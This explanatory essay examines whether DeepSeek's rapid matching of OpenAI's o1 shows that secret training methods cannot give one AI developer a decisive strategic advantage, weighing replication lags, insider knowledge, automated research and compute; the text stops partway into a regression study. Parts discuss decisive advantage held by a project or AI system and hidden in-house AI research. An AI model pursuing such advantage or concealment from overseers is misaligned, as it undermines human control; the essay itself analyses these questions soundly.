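# Whether the fast copying of reasoning models rules out a decisive advantage from algorithmic secrets

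## The copying of o1 and the question it raised

In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1-preview, an AI system that worked through hard problems at length before answering, and kept most of the method behind it secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well on many of the same tests, along with a paper explaining how to build it. Researchers had argued for years about whether one AI developer could pull so far ahead of the others that nobody could stop it. The quick copying of o1 gave them a real case to examine, with release dates and test scores they could compare.

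### What OpenAI showed and what it kept back

A language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more of whatever scored well. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, the trained model corrected its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and dropped approaches that were failing.

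On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest mathematics students in American high schools, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. When the researchers ran o1 64 times per problem and took the most common answer, it solved 83%. More computing power (usually just "compute") improved the score whether it was used for reinforcement learning or while the model was answering, and OpenAI published a graph for each.

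In o1's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2024) described the training only in outline, as "large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain-of-thought" on a mix of public, proprietary and in-house data. The company did not publish the algorithm, the training data, the way it scored the model's attempts or the amount of compute it used. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known reasoning test, tested o1's successor, o3, that December and wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that it could "only speculate" about how o3 worked.

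OpenAI also hid the chains of thought. The post printed a few, but ordinary users saw only a summary written by a model. One stated reason was safety. OpenAI wanted to read the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant not training it to look presentable, and it did not want to show users the raw reasoning. The other stated reason was "competitive advantage". The programmer Simon Willison, who was unhappy about the decision, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies training their models on o1's reasoning (Willison, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and a full chain of thought gives the weaker model much more to learn from than an answer alone.

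### The dates, and how long the copying took

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller, cheaper model called o1-mini. It also published test scores for a better, unreleased model, o1, which OpenAI (2024) described as "the next update, currently in development". On a single attempt at each AIME problem, o1-preview solved 45% and o1 solved 74%. Much of the confusion about how fast the copying went comes from mixing up the release of o1-preview with the publication of o1's scores.

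The first copies arrived in November. On the 20th, DeepSeek (2024) put a model called R1-Lite-Preview online, said that it matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems, and let users watch its reasoning as it ran. That day, one observer wrote in *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* that it looked stronger than o1-preview on mathematics, similar on coding and weaker on everything else. The observer had believed Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and now did not know what to think.

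A week later, Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, released QwQ-32B-Preview. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called it "clearly inspired" by o1 and noted that anyone could already download it as a 20-gigabyte file. In DeepSeek's later tests, it solved 50% of the AIME problems, slightly more than OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored only 54.5%, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview.

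OpenAI had meanwhile finished the model it advertised in September, and paying ChatGPT users got the full o1 on 5 December (VentureBeat, 2024). Outside developers had only the preview until 17 December, when OpenAI gave access to established customers spending at least $1,000 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes the full version of its o1 reasoning model available* (2024). OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*) but did not release it publicly until 16 April 2025. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released version differed from the one shown in December.

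On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released R1 itself. The company gave away the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, under a licence that allowed commercial use, and published a technical report. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the model with the 17 December version of o1. The two were level on the AIME (79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1) and close in programming contests. R1 trailed on GPQA, 71.5% to 75.7%, and on a test of editing code, 53.3% to 61.7%. It was far behind on short factual questions, at 30.1% to 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because researchers in mainland China had trouble getting access to the model. The claim that R1 matched o1 is fair for mathematics and contest programming but overstates R1's performance elsewhere.

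The replication lag, the time between one developer showing a capability and another matching it, depends on which of these dates we count as the start and the end.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview released and o1's scores published, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview online, 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| o1-preview released and o1's scores published, 12 September 2024 | R1 released, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
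| Full o1 released in ChatGPT, 5 December 2024 | R1 released, 20 January 2025 | 46 |
| o1 opened to some outside developers, 17 December 2024 | R1 released, 20 January 2025 | 34 |

The time it took to copy o1 can be put at five weeks or at more than four months, depending on whether one wants the copying to look fast or slow. The 130-day figure is the most defensible for a full match, since rivals knew from 12 September what o1 could do and roughly what kind of training had produced it. But it leaves out whatever time OpenAI had a working method before telling anyone. That omission matters for a question about secrets, because rivals don't know there is anything to copy while a capability stays hidden.

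### Algorithmic secrets and diffusion

OpenAI was guarding what the research organisation RAND calls algorithmic insights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An algorithmic secret is an insight of this kind that its holder has not disclosed.

RAND's researchers sort insights by the stage of development at which they apply. Training insights, such as a better architecture or a better way of cleaning data, improve a model before or during its main training run. Post-training insights improve a model after that run, often cheaply, and include reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI used for o1. Inference insights concern how a finished model is run, and include ways to make it faster or get better answers from it. The discovery that o1 improves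 when it spends longer on a problem fits best here, so o1 drew on two of the categories. The definition excludes model weights, raw data, compute and anything the whole field already knows.

Leaving out weights matters for interpreting the R1 episode. DeepSeek released R1's weights, which gave everyone a working reasoning model, and a report explaining how to make more. The method in the report was DeepSeek's own, and OpenAI's stayed unpublished. Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at George Mason University, wrote a week after the release that DeepSeek had found "a similar algorithm" to OpenAI's (Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*). OpenAI's exact method may therefore have remained secret while losing most of the value of being secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for this with their concept of an insight's shelf life, which can end because something better comes along or because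 somebody else makes the same discovery.

Diffusion is the spread of methods from the developer that found them to everyone else. It happens through published papers, employees who change jobs, leaks, theft, and deductions from products that anyone can buy and study.

### Time leads, capability leads and decisive advantage

A lead can be measured in time, as the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, or in capability, as how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. Faster progress turns the same time lead into a larger capability lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the compute language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are eight months ahead can do the same work with half the compute. If the halving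 time fell to two months, the same eight-month lead would let it do the work with one-sixteenth of the compute.

A sudden jump in capability can also turn a short time lead into a large capability lead. OpenAI's lead with o1 was short, but while it lasted, o1 was far ahead on competition mathematics. By DeepSeek's figures, the best model Anthropic had released by then solved 16% of the AIME problems, and DeepSeek's V3, the model it built R1 from, solved 39%.

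In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system, and it would have the advantage even if it chose not to use it.

That is a very high bar. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, and that a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice now. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 is a doubtful case. Members of an online discussion group on Bostrom's book argued about it in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had immediately attacked Soviet cities with its few bombs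 and kept building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had only just survived losing much of its territory, its army and most of its factories to Germany, and would hardly have collapsed over a few more cities. Grace, who ran the group, found the first view plausible but added that a small group inside the United States would have struggled to do the same. A company is much more like that small group than like a superpower.

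### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Commentary on R1 tends to conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that no developer can keep a monopoly on a method, that no developer can keep a lead, and that no developer can gain a decisive advantage.

The copying of o1 bears most directly on whether a developer can monopolize a method. Within 130 days, OpenAI was no longer the only developer with a capability that, by Ball's account, many observers had thought was years beyond any foreign competitor. Ball concluded more generally that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". One case is weak evidence for a rule about all methods, but it clearly shows that OpenAI did not keep a monopoly on this one.

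A company can keep a lead even if rivals learn each of its methods within months, as long as it is first with the next one. OpenAI, for example, had shown o3 a month before R1 came out. Ball expected a new generation of American chips, which Chinese companies would struggle to buy in the same quantities, to widen the gap between the two countries again.

The claim that no single AI project could gain a decisive advantage is much older than reasoning models. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) opens with a version that Kokotajlo had heard several times, that it is very unrealistic to imagine one AI project breaking away from the rest of the world. He disagreed, and argued that even a gradual rise in AI capabilities (a "soft takeoff") could end with one project in command. In a later reassessment, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he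 argued that nobody managed this in the Industrial Revolution because there were decades for secrets to leak and a whole economy for spies to steal from. But an AI company might need to hoard its ideas for only a few years, or months.

Kokotajlo's point about hoarding shows that whether a lead is decisive does not depend only on how long it lasts. A lead that disappears after six months could still be decisive if its holder can do something irreversible with it in five, while a small lead may never be decisive even if it lasts for decades. A developer might also come to dominate by having much more compute while using methods that everyone knows, and the spread of algorithmic secrets would not prevent that.

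The speed with which DeepSeek and others matched o1 raised the question of whether any developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage by keeping its algorithmic discoveries secret. Some say none could, because if rivals can rebuild the industry's most valuable secret within months, no secret will last long enough to matter. Others reply that o1 was an easy case, a simple method that OpenAI had shown publicly and had already improved on, and that discoveries made by automated research inside a company would give rivals nothing to copy. Still others think compute matters more than secrecy, because the value of an algorithm depends on how much compute its owner has, and compute is what separates the leaders from everyone else.

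## The argument that no developer can keep a decisive secret

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought the important thing about DeepSeek's R1 was how ordinary it was. His early 2025 piece *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* traced the same pattern back to 2018, when OpenAI was working on GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI would get better performance by training on a larger scale, and other companies would match it in "at most a few years but typically months". They used a similar recipe, always a fairly simple one, and usually spent much less than OpenAI because researchers around the world had published many useful tricks in the meantime.

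Brundage argued that building advanced AI takes only scale, meaning computing resources and data worth millions to billions of dollars, and skill, meaning dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers. The United States and China both have plenty of each, so he concluded that there is "no secret ingredient that the US can protect forever". He accepted the popular comparison between R1 and Sputnik, the first satellite, only in the sense that Sputnik showed a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it made a serious effort, not that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology generally.

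Brundage had watched some of this from inside OpenAI, which makes his account more credible. But his essay gives no dates or lags for individual models, and he wrote at the top that some of its claims needed more evidence. He was writing about countries, but his argument also applies to companies, since a company with a monopoly on some capability would give its country one too. The bigger limitation is that he argued only against a monopoly, not against a large lead.

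### Why methods spread

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had said something similar about closed models eight weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. Yu (2024) interviewed him for the Chinese outlet Waves in *Unveiling DeepSeek*, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates into English in full. Yu asked what moat would protect DeepSeek from competitors if it gave its innovations away, and whether others would quickly copy its new model design, which cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. Liang answered that in the face of disruptive technologies, "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that even OpenAI's closed approach could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's moat was its team, whose members built up know-how together and could keep innovating.

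Liang's answer supports only half of the position, because a team that keeps finding new methods can keep its company ahead. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers then needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones: twice as much because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, as in the estimate RAND's researchers cite, a fourfold gap is about sixteen months of progress. That lead is still temporary, but it is much longer than the 130 days between o1's announcement and R1's release.

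Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, gave a different reason in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *State of AI in 2026* (2026). He did not think any company would have a technology that no other company had, mainly because researchers keep changing jobs. He expected budgets and hardware to separate the companies instead. Raschka and Liang agree that secrets will not last, but Liang hopes teams will stay together, in which case they may keep some of their know-how. If researchers move as often as Raschka says, a team gives a company little lasting advantage.

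Methods are also hard to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that, unlike a model's weights, a method is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some methods on. After R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company would make better models but conceded that it would have "less of a lead than we did in previous years" (Fortune, 2025).

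By 2026 the argument had reached the American military. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute compared AI with nuclear weapons in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium and precision equipment are scarce and governments can deny them to others. AI chips are sold around the world, and export controls on them have proved leaky. Dotterrer wrote that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only three months behind the best. He expected the advantage to go to whoever had the compute and the people and was fastest to put new models to use.

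Some of Dotterrer's examples are poor evidence about secrets. The ideas he lists, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), appeared in published papers. Enthusiasts adapted Meta's LLaMA model within weeks of its leak in 2023, but they had the finished model and didn't need to rediscover a hidden method. The copying of o1 is better evidence of how fast rivals can work out what a company is trying to hide.

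### How much insiders know that outsiders do not

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated how much AI companies know that others don't. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published by Redwood, he compared taking a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and learning what its staff know, with staying outside but seeing what he would know some months later. He guessed that the two would be equally useful if he could see 2.5 months ahead. The median view among company staff he had asked was similar.

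Buck thought insiders' most important advantage was knowing how companies train models to behave safely and how they deal with problems that come up. Insiders also hear about new models early, though he thought competition had shortened that head start by pushing companies to release quickly. He ranked knowledge of algorithms last. He doubted that the companies have "that much secret sauce", mainly because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less compute and worse data.

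The 2.5-month figure compares an insider with one well-connected outsider, who hears industry rumours and talks to company researchers all the time, and it counts only information that helps make AI go well. It does not measure how far the leading company is ahead of the next one. A secret method that cut the cost of training by a factor of ten might barely change the figure, because Buck thinks most changes in model design matter little for safety.

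Buck's post also gives evidence that secrets can last. He says that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed. Adding the 130 days between o1's announcement and R1's release gives a lead of about fourteen months. That probably overstates the lead, because the count starts from an early version of the method rather than a finished model.

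The small gap between open-weight and closed models may also be misleading, as Buck admits in a footnote. Developers of open-weight models probably trained them partly on the outputs of stronger models, so their models may be closer to the frontier than their methods are. One commenter on Buck's post believed that companies had kept many trade secrets from the public, and that ideas spread between companies much more than to open-source developers. The commenter was puzzled that the performance gap was still so small, and wondered whether distillation explained it or whether the secrets just didn't matter much. If the commenter is right about how ideas spread, secrecy doesn't give any one company much of an advantage over its closest rivals, but it might still help the few leading companies stay ahead of everyone else.

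### The argument in five premises

Applied to o1, the argument runs as follows.

1. o1's training method was a major advance.
2. OpenAI kept the method secret.
3. Other developers matched o1 within months anyway.
4. Future advances will be like this one, so rivals will match them within months even if the developer keeps them secret.
5. A lead of a few months is too short to be decisive.

If all five are true, no developer will gain a decisive strategic advantage by keeping an algorithmic secret.

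Premises 1 to 3 are about a single case, and premise 4 generalizes from it. Brundage's history supports the generalization, because if companies have been matching OpenAI within months or a few years since 2018, o1 is one example among many. Brundage, Liang and Buck offer little support for premise 5, that a lead of months is too short. The best support for it comes from the older argument that Kokotajlo disputed, in which the leader's rivals are only slightly weaker and form coalitions to offset its advantage.

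Most critics dispute premise 4. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did so in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published within about a week of R1's release. He wrote that companies had only just begun to scale up the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. At that stage, he argued, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong ordinary language model could make a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected this to stop being true very soon, as everyone spent more. On this view, o1 was easy to match because it appeared before companies had scaled up this training, and later advances need not be as easy to match.

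An unnamed Chinese engineer, replying to Amodei in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, thought that any team with enough money and engineering ability could have matched DeepSeek in 2024 or 2025 by following a well-established path, even without OpenAI's data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, has since said that other groups' attempts to replicate R1 suggest DeepSeek's recipe probably does work without OpenAI's outputs. The engineer who replied to Amodei meant the argument as proof that nobody can stop AI from spreading, but it also helps Amodei. If the path to R1 was already well established, the speed of the copying is weak evidence about discoveries that nobody else is close to making.

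People who expect the important advances to come from automated research inside companies also reject premise 4, because rivals would never see those advances.

Premise 2, that OpenAI kept the method secret, is only partly true, because OpenAI had announced the general type of training. An objection to premise 3 is that R1 matched o1 on only some tests, and that OpenAI had already announced o3 by the time R1 came out.

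Several companies may have found the method independently, since Amodei names Anthropic and DeepSeek among the many that had found this kind of training effective. That would support the conclusion, because a company cannot keep a secret that its rivals are about to discover for themselves. It would also make o1 a worse test of how fast rivals can copy a method they have not thought of. But Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about reinforcement learning with chains of thought, which suggests that at least some did not.

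Kokotajlo disputes premise 5, arguing that a few months could be enough. People who think compute matters most can accept all five premises, because they do not expect secrets to decide who leads. For example, Epoch AI doubts in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

### The limits its holders accept

Brundage allowed for one large exception. If companies used automated engineers to improve AI, the result might be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems make better AI systems faster and faster. In that case, he wrote, the United States might be able to create "dramatically better models than China". He argued that even in second place, China would have very powerful military and economic capabilities. That may be enough to persuade Americans that they will have to coexist with China, which was his purpose, but it does not rule out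 a decisive advantage. A country with powerful weapons can still lose to one with much better weapons, and Brundage did not explain why dramatically better models would not have that effect.

Liang cautioned that "replication requires time and cost". In theory, he said, Nvidia's chips contain no secrets and are easy to copy, but a competitor would have to build a team from scratch and catch up with the next generation of technology, so Nvidia's moat remains wide. He was still cautious two years later, in 2026, when he told investors that he expected America to keep its lead in capability for now, according to the leaked minutes discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

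Buck expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the short term, because competition was forcing companies to release models sooner. Anthropic had no plans to release a model called Mythos when he wrote, but it published test results a month after it began using the model internally. He thought the advantage might become much larger near an intelligence explosion. A company whose AI systems sped up its research could pull ahead of its competitors, and once it felt safely ahead it would have less reason to release its best models. Outsiders would hear less about what it was doing, and each month of delay would put them further behind, because the company would be getting more done.

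## The argument that secrets can still be decisive

People who think a secret could still put one developer far ahead have two independent reasons to doubt that the copying of o1 is a good guide. Amodei thought DeepSeek had matched o1 at an unusual moment, when catching up was briefly cheap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and others expected the most important discoveries to come from AI systems doing research inside a company.

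### Why matching o1 was cheap

In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei explained R1 by going through the ways AI models get better. The most basic is to spend more on larger-scale training, which smoothly improves models on a wide range of tasks. As an illustration, he wrote that a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

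Companies also keep finding ways to get the same result for less money, which Amodei called compute multipliers. With a multiplier of two, a company could reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level was falling about fourfold a year. Companies put the savings into better models, spending as much as before or more.

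A compute multiplier that only one company knows about is an algorithmic secret, so these numbers roughly show how much a secret helps. Suppose two companies each spend $10 million, and one of them has a secret multiplier. The rival solves 40% of the tasks, while the company with the secret solves 60% if its multiplier is ten and about 46% if it is two. To pull far ahead, a company would need one very rare secret or three or four lesser ones.

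Companies occasionally find a new kind of training to spend money on. From 2020 to 2023 they mostly increased spending on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from internet text. In 2024 they began to add the reinforcement learning that produced o1. Amodei called the early period, when no company had spent much on this training, a "crossover point". Companies were already working to raise their spending on it to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions, which would make keeping up a hundred or more times as expensive.

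Amodei therefore thought DeepSeek's real innovation was V3, the pretrained model underneath R1, and that people had got excited about the wrong model. V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and it cost a good deal less to train. But costs were falling so fast that he expected a model as good as the American ones to be three or four times cheaper by then. V3 was also worse than those models by about a factor of two, so DeepSeek could have spent an eighth of what American companies had spent a year earlier without beating the trend. Turning V3 into R1 was "probably very cheap". DeepSeek also had substantial resources. Amodei cited reports that it had 50,000 advanced chips, which had cost about $1 billion, and guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many.

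He predicted that such cheap matching would "rapidly cease to be true". A later section compares this prediction with the models released since then. In a ChinaTalk discussion of the essay, he sounded less sure that DeepSeek would drop out. He expected many companies to make models as good as R1 cheaply, while several, probably including DeepSeek, spent much more on better ones. Whether DeepSeek stayed near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get.

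Amodei runs one of DeepSeek's competitors and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips, so he had reasons to play down R1. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong post about the essay, thought he might have left out the most important part, another DeepSeek model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek had trained it using reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and ARC Prize had called it "significantly more important than R1". The commenter asked whether the big companies already knew this would work. If they didn't, DeepSeek had done more than make a cheap copy at a convenient time.

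### What follows if R1 was an easy case

If Amodei is right, people who say that no secret can last lose their best recent example, but this doesn't show that any secret will last.

The question isn't completely open. The pattern Brundage described began years before reasoning models, so the crossover point can't be the only reason that followers catch up.

Amodei also expected money and chips, not secrecy, to separate the leaders from the rest. A company could know exactly how its rival trained a model and still be unable to pay for the training. He thought American companies would soon match DeepSeek's savings because they were making the same kind of progress on their own. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could already make models at or near the frontier. Even if he was right about everything, several companies would be level at the front, and none would have a decisive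 advantage over the others.

### Aschenbrenner's case for secrets

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put much more weight on secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which came out a few months before OpenAI announced o1. He answered histories like Brundage's by arguing that rivals had kept up because AI companies had published everything until a couple of years earlier. Now the leading companies had stopped publishing, and almost all the important progress was happening inside them. He expected much larger gaps to open between companies, between countries, and between private and open models.

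Aschenbrenner estimated the value of the secrets from the rate at which better methods were improving the efficiency of compute, about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. At that rate, two years of progress that nobody else had would be worth ten times as much compute, and four years a hundred times as much. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they could protect their methods. By comparison, he thought export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese companies perhaps threefold.

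He also thought some secrets would be worth more than any amount of compute. Companies were running out of text to train on, and he expected ordinary models to stop improving when they did. He thought the way past this "data wall" would come from work on reinforcement learning and artificially generated training data. A rival that did not know how to get past it would be stuck however many chips it had. That makes such a secret much more valuable than a compute multiplier, which a rival can make up for by spending more.

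Aschenbrenner's historical example was a measurement of graphite. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists then measured graphite wrongly and had nothing to check their result against, so they turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thought ultimately doomed their bomb project. But the secret would have been worth very little if the Germans had measured correctly.

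He expected the key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved a great deal. But he thought companies could protect them, because probably only dozens of people at a company needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed out that trading firms such as Jane Street keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

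The copying of o1 is a problem for this argument. Reinforcement learning was one of the methods Aschenbrenner expected to replace ordinary scaling, and DeepSeek had a working version within a year of his essay. A leak by a spy or an employee would have fit his warning, but DeepSeek seems to have worked out the method for itself. If so, better security at OpenAI would not have kept American companies years ahead. His argument could still hold for a method that is much harder to work out independently.

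### Research that stays inside the company

Amodei wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with extremely capable AI. He added that because AI systems can eventually help build better ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He was writing about countries and chips, not one company's secrets, but other people have applied the same idea to companies.

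In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted four days before R1 came out, the writer Gwern thought that much of the purpose of a model like o1 was to produce training data for the next model. When o1 finds the right answer to a problem, OpenAI can cut the dead ends from the model's reasoning and train a better model on what remains. OpenAI can do this without releasing o1, so outsiders might never see some of the models in the chain.

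The most detailed version of the argument is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, and from 2027 it keeps its best models for itself. *AI 2027* expresses the resulting speedup in algorithmic progress as a multiple of the normal rate, so a multiple of 3 means the company makes three weeks of normal progress in one week.

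| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best internal model | Speed of progress on algorithms | Its best public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times | Agent-1 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Agent-3-mini |

In July 2027 OpenBrain's American rivals release models nearly as good as the one it had in January. A lead of about six months would not have been remarkable in 2025. But if each speed in the table lasts until the next one, OpenBrain has made about 28 months of normal progress on algorithms in that time. This is the strongest reason to think that o1 was a poor test. OpenAI announced o1 and sold access to it, and human researchers did most of the work, so it couldn't show what happens when AI does the research and the company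 releases nothing.

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, and its authors have since become less confident about the dates. In the story, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. In July 2025 the authors pushed back their median forecast for this milestone by a year and a half.

The story also gives little support to the idea that secrecy wins the race. Chinese spies pass on OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2 itself. China still progresses at only about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. OpenBrain stays ahead because it has better AI researchers and twice as much compute as the whole of China.

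Dean (2025), who co-wrote the story, explained in *Security Forecast* why he expected leaks. He estimated that a spy could keep up with a company's most useful insights by getting out only about one kilobyte of text a month. Stealing a model's weights would mean moving about two terabytes, two billion times as much. He thought about 1,000 employees at a leading American company had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. That is far more than Aschenbrenner's dozens, although Aschenbrenner was counting only those who needed the details of a single breakthrough. Dean did expect automation to make secrets easier to keep, because a company whose AI systems did the research could cut the number of people with access to 200 and then to 100. But he thought even 200 people would probably include at least one spy or someone acting under coercion.

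Fast research may also run out of things to discover. *AI 2027* gives an example in which AI speeds up progress 100-fold, and the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every 3.65 days. In the example, the cost might halve only 5 to 10 times before it levels off. The leading company would reach that limit in 18 to 37 days and could then train the model for between a thirtieth and a thousandth of the old cost. Its rivals could reach the same limit later, so the company would have to do something decisive before they caught up. How long its lead would need to last therefore matters a good deal, and Kokotajlo has tried to model this.

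A company would also have to resist selling its best model. In *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum, Whitfill asked what would happen if OpenAI used GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then released GPT-8. A rival could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 after spending far less on research. People who replied thought that companies would use their best models internally and sell weaker or narrower ones, or limit how much outsiders could use them. One added that somebody would probably steal the weights anyway. If companies do restrict their best models this way, Whitfill's objection fails, but the argument then depends on companies giving up revenue from their best products when they need a lot of money for compute.

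### What would count against these arguments

Amodei's explanation of R1 would be wrong if companies with much smaller budgets for reinforcement learning had kept matching the leaders in about four months, even after the leaders began spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. He gave no date, but "rapidly" can hardly mean several years. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) put Chinese companies about eight months behind, further than the three to six months most people assumed. That fits Amodei's prediction, but it is weak evidence about secrets, because Second Thoughts attributed the gap to China's lack of chips and money.

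Comparing two companies with similar resources is a better way to test whether secrecy matters. It would be good evidence that secrets can last if one company kept a method that the other could not match for a year or two, and good evidence that they can't if the companies always caught up with each other within months. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the closest to such a pair, and Second Thoughts predicted that they would keep trading the lead.

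The argument about automated research is harder to test, because a company with a large hidden lead looks the same from outside as a company with no lead. But a company can't hide the results forever if it wants to use them. When it releases a model after months of using a better one internally, that model should beat its rivals by much more than usual. If rivals match it as fast as they matched earlier models, the private research did not produce a growing lead.

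In 2026, only Anthropic's own engineers could use its best model, Mythos, apart from some cybersecurity work. OpenAI still caught up over the next couple of months, and by late spring many people thought its GPT-5.5 was as good as Anthropic's best generally available model, Opus 4.7. This early evidence counts only slightly against a growing lead, because a few months may not be long enough and the comparison did not include Mythos. The evidence would be much stronger if rivals were still level after AI had been doing most of the research at the leading company for a year or more. That could happen if, for example, several companies automated their research at about the same time and their AI systems made the same discoveries.

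## The argument that computing power, not secrecy, sets the lead

If several companies make the same discoveries at about the same time, the one with the most compute will usually benefit most from them. Some people think this largely decides who leads in AI. They can accept that no training method stays secret for long and still expect a few companies to stay ahead for years, because a rival can copy a method far more easily than it can build a comparable data centre.

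Brundage, who thought there was no secret ingredient, also thought chips mattered. He told ChinaTalk that he had complained about an op-ed that took DeepSeek's success as proof that export controls on chips don't matter. Liang has said that money was never DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*).

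A company's training results depend roughly on how much compute it has multiplied by how efficiently its methods use that compute. If one company has ten times as much compute as another and both use the same methods, the larger one stays ten times ahead however good those methods are. The smaller one can catch up only with a method that is ten times as efficient and that the larger one doesn't have. Amodei thought companies found improvements that big only occasionally.

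### How much of performance compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of the difference between language models comes from compute and how much from companies' own techniques. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They calculated each model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data.

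They then fitted this equation to the data:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after an adjustment for guessing. The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect captures any steady advantage a company had over others with the same compute, which Mertens and colleagues call the company's "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model.

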